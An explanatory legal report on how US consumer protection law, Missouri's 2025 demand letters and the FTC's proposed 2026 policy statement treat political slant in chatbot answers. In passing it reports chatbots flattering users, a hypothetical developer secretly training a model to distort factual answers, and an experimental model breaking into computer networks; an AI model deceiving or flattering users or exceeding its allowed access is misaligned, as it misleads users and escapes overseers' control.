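# Consumer Protection Law and the Political Content of Chatbot Answers

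## Consumer protection law and how a chatbot comes to give political answers

In 2025 Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, complained that ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI had placed Donald Trump last when asked to rank the past five presidents on antisemitism. He warned OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft that their chatbots might be breaking Missouri's law against deceptive business practices, according to the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*.

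Bailey could make this threat without any statute on AI or politics. American consumer protection law rests on broad federal and state bans on unfair or deceptive acts or practices in trade, which lawyers call UDAP laws. Officials have mostly used these laws against false advertisements, coercive sales tactics and defective goods. Since 2025, some have argued that they also cover chatbots with a hidden political slant. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban, made its own version of this argument in July 2026 in a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, on which it invited public comment.

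### The federal statute and its state relatives

The federal ban is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. When Congress passed the Act in 1914, Section 5 covered only "unfair methods of competition", which protected honest firms from dishonest rivals. In 1938 Congress added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to protect consumers directly. It defined none of these terms because it thought any list of forbidden tricks would soon be out of date. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so a consumer who feels cheated cannot sue under it. *A 50-State Survey of Consumer Protection Acts* recounts how state legislatures later filled this gap.

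States passed their own consumer protection laws partly because the Supreme Court held in 1941 that the FTC could not pursue practices confined to a single state. *Strengthening State-Level Consumer Protections* (2025), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency for financial products, recounts what followed. In 1967 the FTC and the Council of State Governments published a model statute, which the FTC revised in 1969 and 1970. By 1971, 36 states had passed laws based on it. The model let a state attorney general demand documents before suing and, from 1970, let private citizens sue for damages. Under the 1969 revision, state courts also had to give "due consideration and great weight" to federal decisions under Section 5, which is one reason disputes under state statutes so often depend on what the FTC has said.

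*Overview of State Consumer Protection Laws* finds that no two states appear to have identical statutes, and that they differ even on who may bring a private suit. Every state and the District of Columbia authorises its attorney general to enforce the local UDAP law in court, as Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* explains. Private remedies vary more. In Colorado, for example, a deceived consumer may recover actual losses or $500, whichever is greater, and up to three times the losses on clear and convincing evidence of bad faith, according to Justia's *Consumer Protection Laws*. A company that offers one chatbot nationwide is therefore subject to enforcement by the FTC and 51 attorneys general and, in many places, to private suits by its users.

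### The tests for deception and unfairness

The working definition of deception comes from a letter to Congress in which the FTC (1983) boiled down decades of decided cases to three elements:

1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer.
2. The FTC judges it from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does about the product.

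One of the cases behind the letter concerned a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle". The seller argued that the phrase was puffery, which is vague or exaggerated praise that ordinary buyers do not take seriously and the law does not treat as a promise. The FTC disagreed, reasoning that the phrase, alongside the seller's other inflated claims, would make buyers more likely to believe that this antenna performed better than others, and people buy antennas for their performance. The reasonable-consumer element also protects sellers. A baker in Ohio who sells "Danish pastry" does not legally deceive anyone, even though a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

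A seller can mislead consumers without stating anything false. An implied claim is a message that consumers take from marketing or design even though nobody states it. The FTC can sometimes identify such a claim from the advertisement alone, but in other cases it needs outside evidence of what reasonable consumers understood. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Disclaimers help only if people notice and understand them, so fine print may not correct a misleading headline.

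The FTC treats opinions more leniently than factual claims. It generally does not challenge a correctly stated opinion if consumers understand its source and limits, but it may act if the speaker does not honestly hold the opinion or if the audience reasonably takes it as a statement of fact. Intent is not one of the three elements of deception, but it helps the FTC's case. If a seller meant to convey a message, the FTC presumes that consumers who received it were reasonable and infers that it mattered to them.

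Unfairness concerns injury, so a company can act unfairly without misleading anyone. The FTC once read the word broadly. In 1978 it proposed limiting television advertising of sugary foods on children's programmes. The Washington Post's editorial board mocked it as a would-be "great national nanny", and Congress curbed the agency's powers. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares this episode with the chatbot proposal. In December 1980 the FTC wrote to two senators setting out a narrower test, which Congress put into the statute in 1994. The injury to consumers must be substantial, consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid it, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it.

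In the letter's plainest example, a company's servicemen took apart customers' home furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy services or replacement parts. The owners lost money, they could hardly avoid the loss, and the tactic benefited neither buyers nor competition. By contrast, the FTC said that emotional and other subjective harms will not ordinarily count, and that it would not ban an advertisement merely because it offends some viewers' "tastes or social beliefs". That statement gives little support to an unfairness case about political answers, which may help explain why officials have relied mainly on deception. State officials have somewhat more freedom to allege unfairness, since only a small fraction of states adopted the FTC's 1980 definition.

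### What the FTC can do to a company

The FTC's powers look strong at the start of a case but much weaker when it comes to money. According to the agency's overview of its authority (FTC, 2025), its main investigative tool in consumer protection matters is the civil investigative demand, an order to hand over documents, give testimony or answer written questions before any lawsuit is filed. A company that objects must first petition the Commission. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to compel it. Under a separate power, the agency can order companies to file special reports for a study, even when it is not investigating a particular violation.

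If the FTC has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, it can issue a complaint. The company may contest the complaint, first before an administrative law judge, then before the commissioners and finally in a federal court of appeals. Or it may settle through a consent order, in which it accepts binding duties without admitting liability and gives up judicial review. The FTC can also ask a federal court directly for an injunction to stop the conduct.

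Fines are harder to get than many people suppose. Under Section 5 the FTC can seek civil penalties in three situations:

- A company violates a final order that already binds it.
- A company knowingly breaks a trade regulation rule, which the FTC can adopt only after finding the practice to be prevalent and offering hearings.
- A company engages in a practice despite actual knowledge that the FTC has condemned it in a fully litigated case against somebody else.

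A developer that the FTC accuses of deception for the first time, on a theory that no rule or litigated case has established, falls into none of these. A policy statement would not change that because it does not carry the force of law, as the law firm ZwillGen points out in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026).

For years the FTC got around the difficulty by asking courts for refunds together with an injunction. The Supreme Court unanimously ended the practice in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (Justia, 2021), a case about Scott Tucker, whose payday-lending companies had been ordered by a lower court to pay $1.27 billion. The Court held that Section 13(b), the provision the FTC had relied on, authorises injunctions but not restitution or the surrender of profits. The FTC can still win money for consumers, but it must first complete its administrative process and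 obtain a final order, and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That would be hard to prove in a case based on a novel theory of chatbot design.

This makes the consent order the most consequential outcome for a developer. It turns a general duty not to deceive into specific promises, and each later breach can bring a penalty. State attorneys general work under different constraints. *AMG Capital* interpreted one section of a federal statute, so it did not change the remedies in state UDAP laws.

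### Where a political answer comes from

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Several of the developer's decisions affect how the chatbot responds when a user asks it to rank presidents.

A model learns patterns from its training data, the text that the developer collected. If that text contains more criticism of one president than of another over antisemitism, the model's answers will tend to do the same, whether or not anyone intended this. The developer does, however, decide which sources to include, filter out or repeat.

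**Fine-tuning.** The developer next trains the model further on examples of good answers. Often people compare pairs of answers, and the training rewards the kind they prefer. In other cases a model grades answers against written principles. A chatbot trained by raters who like a confident ranking will answer differently from one trained by raters who like a survey of opposing views. ZwillGen observes that training on people's preferences also makes models flatter their users, because people enjoy agreement.

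**System prompts** are standing instructions that the company places before each conversation, usually hidden from the user. A line telling the model to avoid taking sides, or to treat certain outlets as unreliable, takes effect immediately, without retraining.

A developer may train the model to refuse some requests, or add a filter that blocks them. A rule against ranking living politicians would have prevented the Missouri dispute. A rule that covered only one party's politicians would itself be slanted.

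Many chatbots search the web and summarise the pages they find. The answer then depends on which pages the search returns and which of them the model relies on, so it can change from one week to the next even if the model stays the same.

ZwillGen concludes that a model has no natural, neutral state for a developer to distort, since engineers have to build accuracy and neutrality into it. To illustrate this, its lawyers asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. ChatGPT picked Franklin Roosevelt, Einstein and Martin Luther King; Claude picked Roosevelt, King and Henry Ford; Gemini named the same three as Claude in a different order. A single question put to each system is thin evidence, and it cannot show whether the differences come from the data, as ZwillGen suggests, or from fine-tuning. It does show that competent systems can disagree where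 no answer is plainly correct. The EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, likewise told the FTC that language models are not objective representations of truth. Both were arguing against the FTC's proposal, but the technical point is sound. Even without a neutral starting point, though, a developer can still add a slant on purpose and not disclose it.

### Deliberate choices, by-products and errors

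Which legal theories apply depends on why a chatbot gave a particular answer. Suppose a chatbot ranks a president last. The developer may have instructed it to mark that president down. That would be steering, which means deliberately designing a model so that its answers serve an objective other than the one the user set or would expect. Or the training text may have produced the ranking without anyone at the company choosing it or perhaps even noticing it. The model may also have made a factual error, such as attributing to the president a remark that somebody else made. Engineers call this kind of fluent fabrication a hallucination.

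The FTC's proposal targets intentional steering and largely excuses hallucinations as a limit of the technology, according to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog of the law firm Covington. Sayyed (2026), who disputes much of the proposal, calls this distinction a sensible limiting principle. ZwillGen thinks the distinction is less clear. A model may correctly name Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name her son, because it learned the association in only one direction. How often it guesses in such cases, instead of responding that it does not know, depends partly on a threshold that engineers set. On this view, some errors also result from a choice about how much error to tolerate.

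A slant that is a by-product is even harder to classify, because a developer that discovers it and leaves it there has made a decision of a sort, and so has one that trains it away. Users also can't tell the causes apart, because they see only the ranking. An official needs training records, instructions to raters and system prompts to do so. Bailey demanded internal records on how the companies select, curate or censor inputs. The power to investigate therefore matters in these cases even if no lawsuit follows.

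### Whom the First Amendment restrains

The First Amendment limits what federal and state governments may do about speech, but it does not bind private companies. The Constitution therefore allows a developer to build a chatbot that praises one party and disparages the other, much as it allows a newspaper to endorse a candidate, and a user who objects has no First Amendment claim against the company. An attorney general or the FTC, however, acts as the government when enforcing a UDAP law, so the First Amendment applies. Courts let officials punish misleading advertising because commercial speech, meaning speech that proposes a transaction, has weaker protection than other speech. Courts are far more hostile to viewpoint discrimination, in which the penalty depends on the opinion expressed. A complaint about a chatbot's ranking of presidents can be framed as an objection to a false sales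 promise or to the ranking itself, and the government's power to act depends heavily on how a court interprets the complaint.

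## Missouri's 2025 demand letters and the reach of state statutes

The Missouri dispute started with a blog post by MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group that campaigns against what it regards as censorship by technology companies. On June 23, 2025, its researchers asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta AI put Donald Trump last. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek put him first. Microsoft's Copilot declined to rank them.

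The chatbots gave very different reasons for their answers. Gemini cited Trump's remark about "very fine people on both sides" after the 2017 rally in Charlottesville, which the group calls a hoax because Trump went on to condemn neo-Nazis. DeepSeek mentioned the same rally but counted Trump's response in his favour. Meta AI marked Trump down for overreach because he had threatened Harvard's tax-exempt status over alleged antisemitism. Its choice of Joe Biden for first place was badly supported, since it acknowledged that its search results contained nothing direct about his views. According to The Forward's *After AI chatbots rank Trump low on antisemitism, Missouri’s top lawyer threatens*, when the Jewish Telegraphic Agency later asked ChatGPT the question, it cited Trump's dinner with the antisemite Nick Fuentes, his use of the slur "shylock" and his charge that Jews who vote for Democrats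 are disloyal.

### What the letters demanded

Andrew Bailey's office wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on July 9, less than two weeks after the post appeared. The letter to Microsoft, from the Missouri Attorney General (2025), carries the signature of James Lawson, the acting chief of staff, and a footnote to the blog post. Its legal claim is short. Lawson wrote that Microsoft's representations about its services might be inaccurate, and that this would bring the company under the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, the state's UDAP law. He then made four requests, which Kelley Drye's *State AGs, and Mark Twain, Hold Companies Accountable for AI Use* summarises in much the same terms for all four companies:

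1. Has the company ever had a policy or practice of designing its algorithms to disfavour people for their political affiliation or positions, including by choosing inputs for reasons other than accuracy?
2. Does it have reason to believe that its algorithms have this effect in practice?
3. It should hand over all documents about using the AI system to ban, demote, suppress or otherwise obscure any input so as to produce a "deliberately curated response".
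4. It should hand over all documents and communications about the training data, weighting or design behind Trump's ranking, and about any decision to put certain narratives of the nation's founding ahead of historical fact.

The third request could cover almost every record of how a company trained its model, as Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* points out. Developers filter and weight text at every stage, mostly for nonpolitical reasons.

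Bailey's press release called these "formal demand" letters, and The Forward reported that the companies had until July 23 to explain themselves. The letter to Microsoft is milder. In it, Lawson asked for "voluntary compliance" and for answers at the company's earliest convenience. Lawson set no deadline, but asked Microsoft to get in touch if the answers would take more than 30 days.

### Weak points in the complaint

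Missouri's plainest mistake was to threaten Microsoft over an answer that Copilot had not given. Lawson told Microsoft that Copilot was one of three chatbots that had rated Trump "dead last", but the post he cited lists it as the one that refused to answer. Bailey's press release is inconsistent, since it includes Copilot among the platforms that gave "deeply misleading answers" but names only the other three as having ranked Trump last.

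The evidence against the other companies was also thin. MRC Free Speech America described one prompt and no repeat runs. According to the chatbots' own answers, ChatGPT's training data ended in October 2023 and Grok's in February 2025, and some of the chatbots searched the web while others did not. Running the prompt again on another day might well have produced a different ranking.

A deception case also needs a misleading claim, and Lawson did not identify one. He attributed to the companies a "rosy narrative" in which chatbots simply collect facts from the web and pass them on without bias, but he quoted no Microsoft advertisement, product page or terms of service containing it. Above the Law, a legal news site, objects that consumer fraud law punishes lies told to sell a product, whereas here the answers are the product. This is slightly overstated, because a product's design can imply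 a claim, but an official who relies on an implied claim must state what it is. Brown (2025), in *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump*, adds that no ranking of presidents can be objectively right, because any ranking depends on the ranker's values. Whether such a ranking can count as a misrepresentation is a separate legal question.

Both Platformer and Above the Law asked why Bailey had not written to xAI. That same week Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", which would seem relevant to an official worried about antisemitism. Bailey probably left xAI out because Grok had ranked Trump first. This undermines the consumer protection theory, because if presenting a contested ranking as neutral fact deceives customers, it does so whether Trump is ranked first or last. Apart from the error about Copilot, Bailey's office chose its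 targets by how their chatbots ranked Trump, and a court could easily see that as viewpoint discrimination. Genevieve Lakier, a First Amendment scholar at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that Bailey's power to enforce consumer law does not let him threaten enforcement to change how chatbots rank the president.

### What happened afterwards

OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment to Platformer or did not reply. Any answers the companies sent to Missouri do not appear to be public, and the letters do not appear to have led to a lawsuit.

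Bailey left office within two months, and Catherine Hanaway succeeded him on September 8, 2025. The Missouri Attorney General's (2025) summary of her first 100 days covers violent crime, roofing fraud, opioid-like drugs and children's safety online, including the danger from AI systems that lack safeguards. It does not mention the rankings. Bailey's press release is still on the office's website, in a section headed "OLD Bailey Press Releases".

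Hanaway has continued to press AI companies on other matters. In August 2026, Missouri joined a letter to OpenAI from the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) about an experimental model that had broken into several computer networks. They complained of poor safety controls, not political slant.

### What Missouri's statute requires

The Act would have strongly supported a better-prepared complaint. As set out in Missouri Revised Statutes' *Unlawful practices, penalty* (2022), it bans deception, misrepresentation, unfair practices and the concealment or omission of a material fact in connection with the sale or advertisement of merchandise, a term that includes services. It applies to conduct before, during or after the sale.

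The attorney general sets the details by rule. The Missouri Secretary of State's *Fraudulent and Omissive Acts and Practices* (2002) defines deception as anything that has the "tendency or capacity" to mislead or that tends to create a false impression. Officials do not have to prove that the company knew its claim was misleading, meant to mislead, or was even careless. They also do not have to prove reliance, meaning that a consumer believed the claim and acted on it.

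On both points Missouri resembles Section 5. Intent becomes decisive in Missouri only in a criminal case, since a person who knowingly breaks the law in order to defraud commits a felony. The larger differences lie elsewhere:

- **The audience.** Missouri's definition of deception does not mention the reasonable consumer of the federal test.
- **Materiality.** Missouri's general definition of deception leaves out this federal element, although the rules on omissions and untrue statements include it. They also define it broadly, to cover any fact likely to make a reasonable consumer change behaviour substantially, and not only facts that affect a purchase.
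- **Opinions.** Under Missouri's rules an "assertion" may convey an opinion or a value as well as a fact. This helps an official who wants to treat a ranking as an assertion. To be a misrepresentation, though, it must still conflict with the facts.
- **Undiscovered facts.** A company can be liable for omitting something that it did not know but would have learned "upon reasonable inquiry".

The rule on undiscovered facts matters most for a slant that nobody intended. A developer that never tested its model for political slant could be in the same legal position as one that found a slant and kept quiet. The state would still have to prove that the slant exists and is material. The law is more lenient about a model's factual errors. Under the penalty section published by FindLaw, a company owes no civil penalty if it proves that a violation was a genuine error and that it had reasonable procedures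 to prevent such errors. A developer with good testing records would therefore be much safer than one without them.

The Act is harder to apply to free chatbots, because it concerns sales and advertisements and many users pay nothing. A private plaintiff must have bought something, according to vLex's *Section 8 Sale or Advertisement* (2013), and only the attorney general can sue over advertising alone. *Mo. Rev. Stat. § 407.010* defines an advertisement to include any attempt to induce a person "to enter into any obligation". The state could argue that a user who accepts terms of service takes on an obligation, though a developer would surely contest that.

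In Colorado, certain violations depend on the company's state of mind. The legislature loosened that requirement in 2019 by adding recklessness to the mental states that suffice, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protection Act*. An honest mistake could therefore fall outside those provisions and still count as deception in Missouri.

### The power to demand documents

Under the section on investigations published by FindLaw, Missouri's attorney general can issue a civil investigative demand without evidence of a violation if he believes that an inquiry into a possible violation would be in the public interest. The demand must name the law at issue and the alleged violation, describe the material "with reasonable specificity" and set a date for its return. It may not require privileged documents or anything a court could not subpoena.

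The July letter to Microsoft was a voluntary request, not such a demand, although Bailey's office had issued one to Google and Meta only twelve days earlier. That investigation concerned the companies' treatment of content about firearms, according to the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Issues A Demand Letter To Google And Meta* (2025). A voluntary letter brings the sender the same publicity, does not have to meet any test of specificity, and gives the company no formal order to ask a court to set aside. However, the company can ignore it.

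If Hanaway or a later attorney general turned the four requests into a formal demand, Missouri's courts might well enforce at least part of it. A decision published by Missouri Courts affirmed enforcement of a demand that Bailey's office sent Planned Parenthood while investigating a transgender clinic for young people. In a second Planned Parenthood case, the trial judge held that the Act authorised the demand but ordered the organisation to produce only some of the documents (Missouri Courts, 2025). Hanaway has also sued Advanced Micro Targeting, a company that gathers petition signatures, after it refused to cooperate with an investigation under the Act, according to the Missouri Attorney General. The request for every document about suppressing "any particular input" would be the hardest to defend as specific enough. A developer could also argue that the investigation was retaliatory and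 violated the First Amendment.

The attorney general can also make any rules necessary to enforce the Act, a broader rule-making power than the FTC's. A rule of this kind requiring age checks on pornographic websites took effect during Hanaway's first 100 days, and Pornhub announced that it would leave Missouri rather than comply. Bailey had earlier proposed a rule on social media platforms' algorithms.

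### How the count of violations drives the penalty

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence under Section 5, but states can. In Missouri, a court may award up to $1,000 per violation. The penalty section does not define a violation, so the total depends largely on what the court counts as one.

Colorado's current statute, published by Counsel Stack, allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation and counts each consumer or transaction as a separate violation. The maximum rises to $50,000 if the victim is elderly. In Texas, the maximum was $10,000 at the start of 2025, when Holt's *H.B. No. 3081* proposed doubling it.

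Suppose a developer falsely advertises its chatbot as politically neutral. In each of the three states, 100,000 users see the advertisement and then ask ten political questions each. Using the earlier $10,000 figure for Texas, the maximum penalties would be as follows.

| What the court counts | Violations | Missouri ($1,000) | Texas ($10,000) | Colorado ($20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advertisement | 1 | $1,000 | $10,000 | Not available: the statute counts consumers or transactions |
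| Each user | 100,000 | $100 million | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Each answer | 1,000,000 | $1 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion, if an answer is a "transaction" |

In Missouri the same conduct could bring a penalty of $1,000 or $1 billion, depending on how violations are counted. Counting each answer as a violation seems the least defensible method in this example, because the false claim is in the advertisement. This method would make more sense if the state argued that each slanted answer was itself deceptive, but the state would then be penalising the political content directly, where the First Amendment objection is strongest.

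A cap on total penalties can matter more than the penalty per violation. The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Civil penalties* (2018) set a maximum of $2,000 per violation and $500,000 for any related series of violations, so the developer in the example would have owed Colorado no more than $500,000. The legislature raised the maximum per violation to $20,000 in 2019, and the current text has no cap on the total for ordinary violations. The most the developer could owe is now 4,000 times as high.

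Courts do not always come near these limits. A Missouri court found 15 violations by a building contractor who had falsely advertised that he was licensed and insured, and charged $500 for each, or $7,500 in total, as Ott Law reports. In March 2026, however, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about the dangers its platforms posed to children. The jury counted 37,500 violations and awarded the maximum of $5,000 for each, according to MLex. A second finding, that Meta had engaged in unconscionable practices, doubled the amount to $375 million. The state had sought about $2 billion, based on 208,000 teenage users a month, as Quartz reports. A juror said the jury had made its own estimate of how many teenagers the conduct affected. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would appeal.

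The New Mexico case shows that a jury will count tens of thousands of users, at least when it believes a company hid a danger to children. Jurors might be less generous to a state complaining that adults had read an unflattering list of presidents. Missouri could also seek restitution, but only for people with an "ascertainable loss", which users of a free chatbot would struggle to show.

A settlement would increase the developer's potential liability. Missouri Revised Statutes' *Violation of injunction or restitution order, civil penalty* (2023) sets a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation for breaching a court order or a consent judgment. If the developer in the example settled by promising political neutrality and then broke the promise, the maximum penalty would be $500 million if each user counted as one violation.

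### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Lawson also warned Microsoft that it might lose the "safe harbor" that federal law provides to "neutral publishers" if its answers were slanted. He was referring to Section 230, a 1996 provision that generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that somebody else provides. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but usually not Meta.

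Section 230 does not require neutrality. Brown explains that its protection depends on who created the content, regardless of whether the company advertised it as neutral fact. Bailey's press release came closer to the law than Lawson's letter because it distinguished platforms that host other people's content from companies that create their own. It then blurred that distinction by adding that the companies had falsely advertised their content as neutral.

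The main difficulty is whether a chatbot's answer counts as somebody else's content. A developer could argue that it does, because the model learned its patterns from text other people wrote, the user supplied the question, and no employee saw the answer before the user did. Search engines have long displayed short extracts from other people's pages, and a chatbot that summarises a page does something similar.

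The argument against immunity starts from the statute's definition of a content provider, which includes anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the content. A language model composes new sentences, and the developer chose its training data, fine-tuning and system prompt. Brown accepts that chatbots create content rather than merely carry it. This seems the better view for a ranking of presidents, because no third party wrote that list. The case for immunity is stronger where a chatbot quotes a web page or follows one closely. A single answer can contain both kinds of text. Meta AI's answer, for instance, combined its own ranking with a point about Harvard's finances that it attributed to S&P Global.

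The threat to remove Section 230 immunity adds little to Missouri's case. Section 230 is a defence, and a company that loses it is liable only if some other law forbids what the company did. The defence would hardly apply to a false marketing claim, since the company wrote the marketing itself. Losing immunity would matter far more in other disputes, such as a libel suit by somebody whom a chatbot had falsely accused of a crime. The more firmly Missouri insists that the companies deliberately shaped the rankings, the more those rankings look like the companies' own speech, for which they could claim First Amendment protection.

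### Other attorneys general and chatbots

Austin Knudsen, the Republican attorney general of Montana, tried this theory before Bailey did, in a 2024 letter to Google about Gemini under Montana's UDAP law. His letter has a clearer structure than Missouri's. Knudsen quoted Google's claim that it aimed to provide "high-quality and accurate" information, alleged that the company had deliberately built Gemini to give inaccurate information where that suited its political preferences, and objected that it had not told consumers. According to Fox Business' *Montana AG claims Google Gemini has 'political bias'*, he also suggested that Google might have broken civil rights law if it had directed employees to build a system that discriminates by race. Knudsen identified a representation, a contrary design and an omission, which together come much closer to a deception claim than a complaint about one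 ranking does, though he would still have needed evidence of what Google intended.

Attorneys general of both parties have used UDAP laws against AI companies since then, mostly over matters other than politics. The day after Missouri sent its letters, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest's automated lending decisions had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, according to Kelley Drye. The settlement required Earnest to test its models and keep records of its decisions. Texas had earlier settled with another AI company under its own UDAP law. In 2025 the state opened an investigation into whether AI developers were misleading children into thinking chatbots offered real therapy, according to the law firm Hudson Cook.

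Child safety has produced the broadest agreement. In August 2025 a bipartisan group of 44 attorneys general wrote to the leading AI companies about harm to children, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (2025). Another multistate letter in December 2025 concerned "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, meaning answers that flatter users or encourage false beliefs. Lawsuits followed in 2026. Kentucky sued the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot companion service, in what Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes as the first case by a state over an AI chatbot. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, according to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. Eleven days later a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI about its advertising,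 its use of data, its treatment of minors and its models' sycophancy, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*.

Democratic attorneys general have also brought deception claims. Arizona's lawsuit, announced in the Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, concerns what the company told the public about ChatGPT's safety. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California made similar allegations in November 2026 and also called OpenAI a public nuisance.

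These cases give little support to a claim about political slant. A state that accuses OpenAI of exaggerating ChatGPT's safety can compare the company's statements with its test results and with injuries to users, and no court has to decide which political opinion is correct. Sycophancy is closer to politics, because a model that flatters its users will also tend to agree with them about presidents, whichever one they prefer. An attorney general could object to this in conservative and liberal conversations alike, without saying which president should be ranked last.

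## The FTC's 2026 proposal on undisclosed steering

Under the policy statement the FTC proposed on July 1, 2026, a company may violate Section 5 if it deliberately designs an AI system to pursue an objective that users did not set and would not expect, and does not tell them. This theory does not depend on any particular answer. An investigator applying it to Missouri's complaint would ask how Google built Gemini and what Google told the public about it, and would treat Gemini's ranking of Donald Trump only as possible evidence of an undisclosed objective.

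The federal theory's focus on hidden design makes it closer to ordinary deception law than Missouri's letters were. The FTC also had to explain when Section 5 overrides state AI laws, but its explanation was much less convincing.

### Executive Order 14365

Both tasks came from President Trump, whose administration had first tried to block state AI laws through Congress. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws. An attempt to attach a moratorium to a defence bill also failed, according to Moriarty's *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026). An executive order can instruct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needed an existing federal statute that might override the state laws.

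On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It provided for a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and a Federal Communications Commission proceeding on national disclosure rules that would override conflicting state ones. Section 7 gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deception preempts "State laws that require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".

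That wording implies that such laws exist. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), Trump's example in the order was Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which he claimed could "force AI models to produce false results". Trump had already contrasted accuracy with ideology in a July 2025 order that barred federal agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas".

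The FTC missed its March 2026 deadline by almost four months, and in the meantime Colorado replaced the law that Trump had complained about. The Commission, which had no Democratic members at the time, approved the draft 2-0. It appeared in the Federal Register on July 7, and the FTC accepted comments until July 31. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson asked businesses and consumers to report "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends" (FTC, 2026). In *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, Rozen and Godoy (2026) described the proposal as the latest attempt by conservatives to use federal power against chatbots they believe are biased against them.

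### The argument in five steps

The FTC's reasoning follows the test for deception from its 1983 letter:

1. AI companies represent, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim to produce the best output possible within technical and resource limits.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect a system to pursue the objectives they give it, and they usually expect truth and accuracy to be among those objectives.
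3. A company defeats this expectation if it designs the system to put some other objective first and does not disclose that it has done so.
4. The difference is material, because it affects whether people use the system and how far they rely on it.
5. The undisclosed steering is therefore likely to deceive consumers, whatever the company's motive.

The FTC's main example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to correct what the company regards as "historical injustices". Suppose a user asks what share of American patents in 1880 went to women, and the company has trained the model to inflate the figure. The question has a correct answer, the company has deliberately trained the model not to give it, and the user has no way of knowing. If the company also advertises the model as accurate, this looks like ordinary deception. A ranking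 of presidents is much harder to fit into the argument because there is no agreed correct answer from which to measure a distortion.

Moriarty, a former adviser at the FTC, distinguishes claims about a model from claims in its answers. Some of the FTC's language suggests that it wants to punish companies whose chatbots express progressive views, but its legal analysis covers only what companies lead people to believe about their products. Under that analysis, a developer could build a left-wing chatbot and sell it as one, and would risk liability only if it led users to expect something else.

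The FTC's use of implied claims limits that freedom. The agency infers a promise to give the best answer partly from advertising and partly from what it calls the "inherent value proposition" of AI systems as tools for solving human problems. On this view, a company makes the promise merely by offering a general-purpose chatbot. If it steers the chatbot away from the best answer, it must say so clearly enough to change what users expect, and a notice buried in the terms of service would not be enough.

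The FTC recognises that a user might expect a chatbot to balance "succinctness, clarity, relevance, accuracy and other objectives", in a passage quoted by IAPP's *A view from DC*. It accepts that systems usually pursue several objectives at once, some of them unstated, and that consumers often expect this. It also concedes in a footnote that it may be difficult to draw an exact line around what counts as bias. These concessions make the proposal more realistic but less useful as guidance, because a developer needs to know which unstated objectives users already expect, and the FTC offers no test for deciding that.

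The theory also extends beyond politics. Moriarty notes that users might reasonably expect a chatbot to recommend products in their interest rather than an advertiser's, to keep their data reasonably secure, and to use personal information only for the purpose they gave it for. A company that did otherwise without telling users would face the same argument. Arnold & Porter warns that a firm that fine-tunes another company's model for its own customers could also face an inquiry, even though it controls little of the underlying system.

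The proposal would give the FTC, under this administration or a later one, a reason to examine the design of almost any consumer chatbot. This is an odd result for an administration that wanted lighter regulation of AI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it had asked the FTC to reconsider earlier orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". That December, the agency set aside a consent order against Rytr, a generative AI company, a decision it cites in the proposal as a sign of its restraint.

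### The evidence behind the premises

The FTC relies on marketing to show what companies promise. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), it quotes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", and similar material from OpenAI. It also quotes vaguer lines, such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". A customer could hold a company to the word "accurate", but "thinking partner" contains very little that anyone could test. The FTC also combines slogans from competing companies into one promise that it attributes to the whole industry, although a deception case would have to be about what one company told its own customers.

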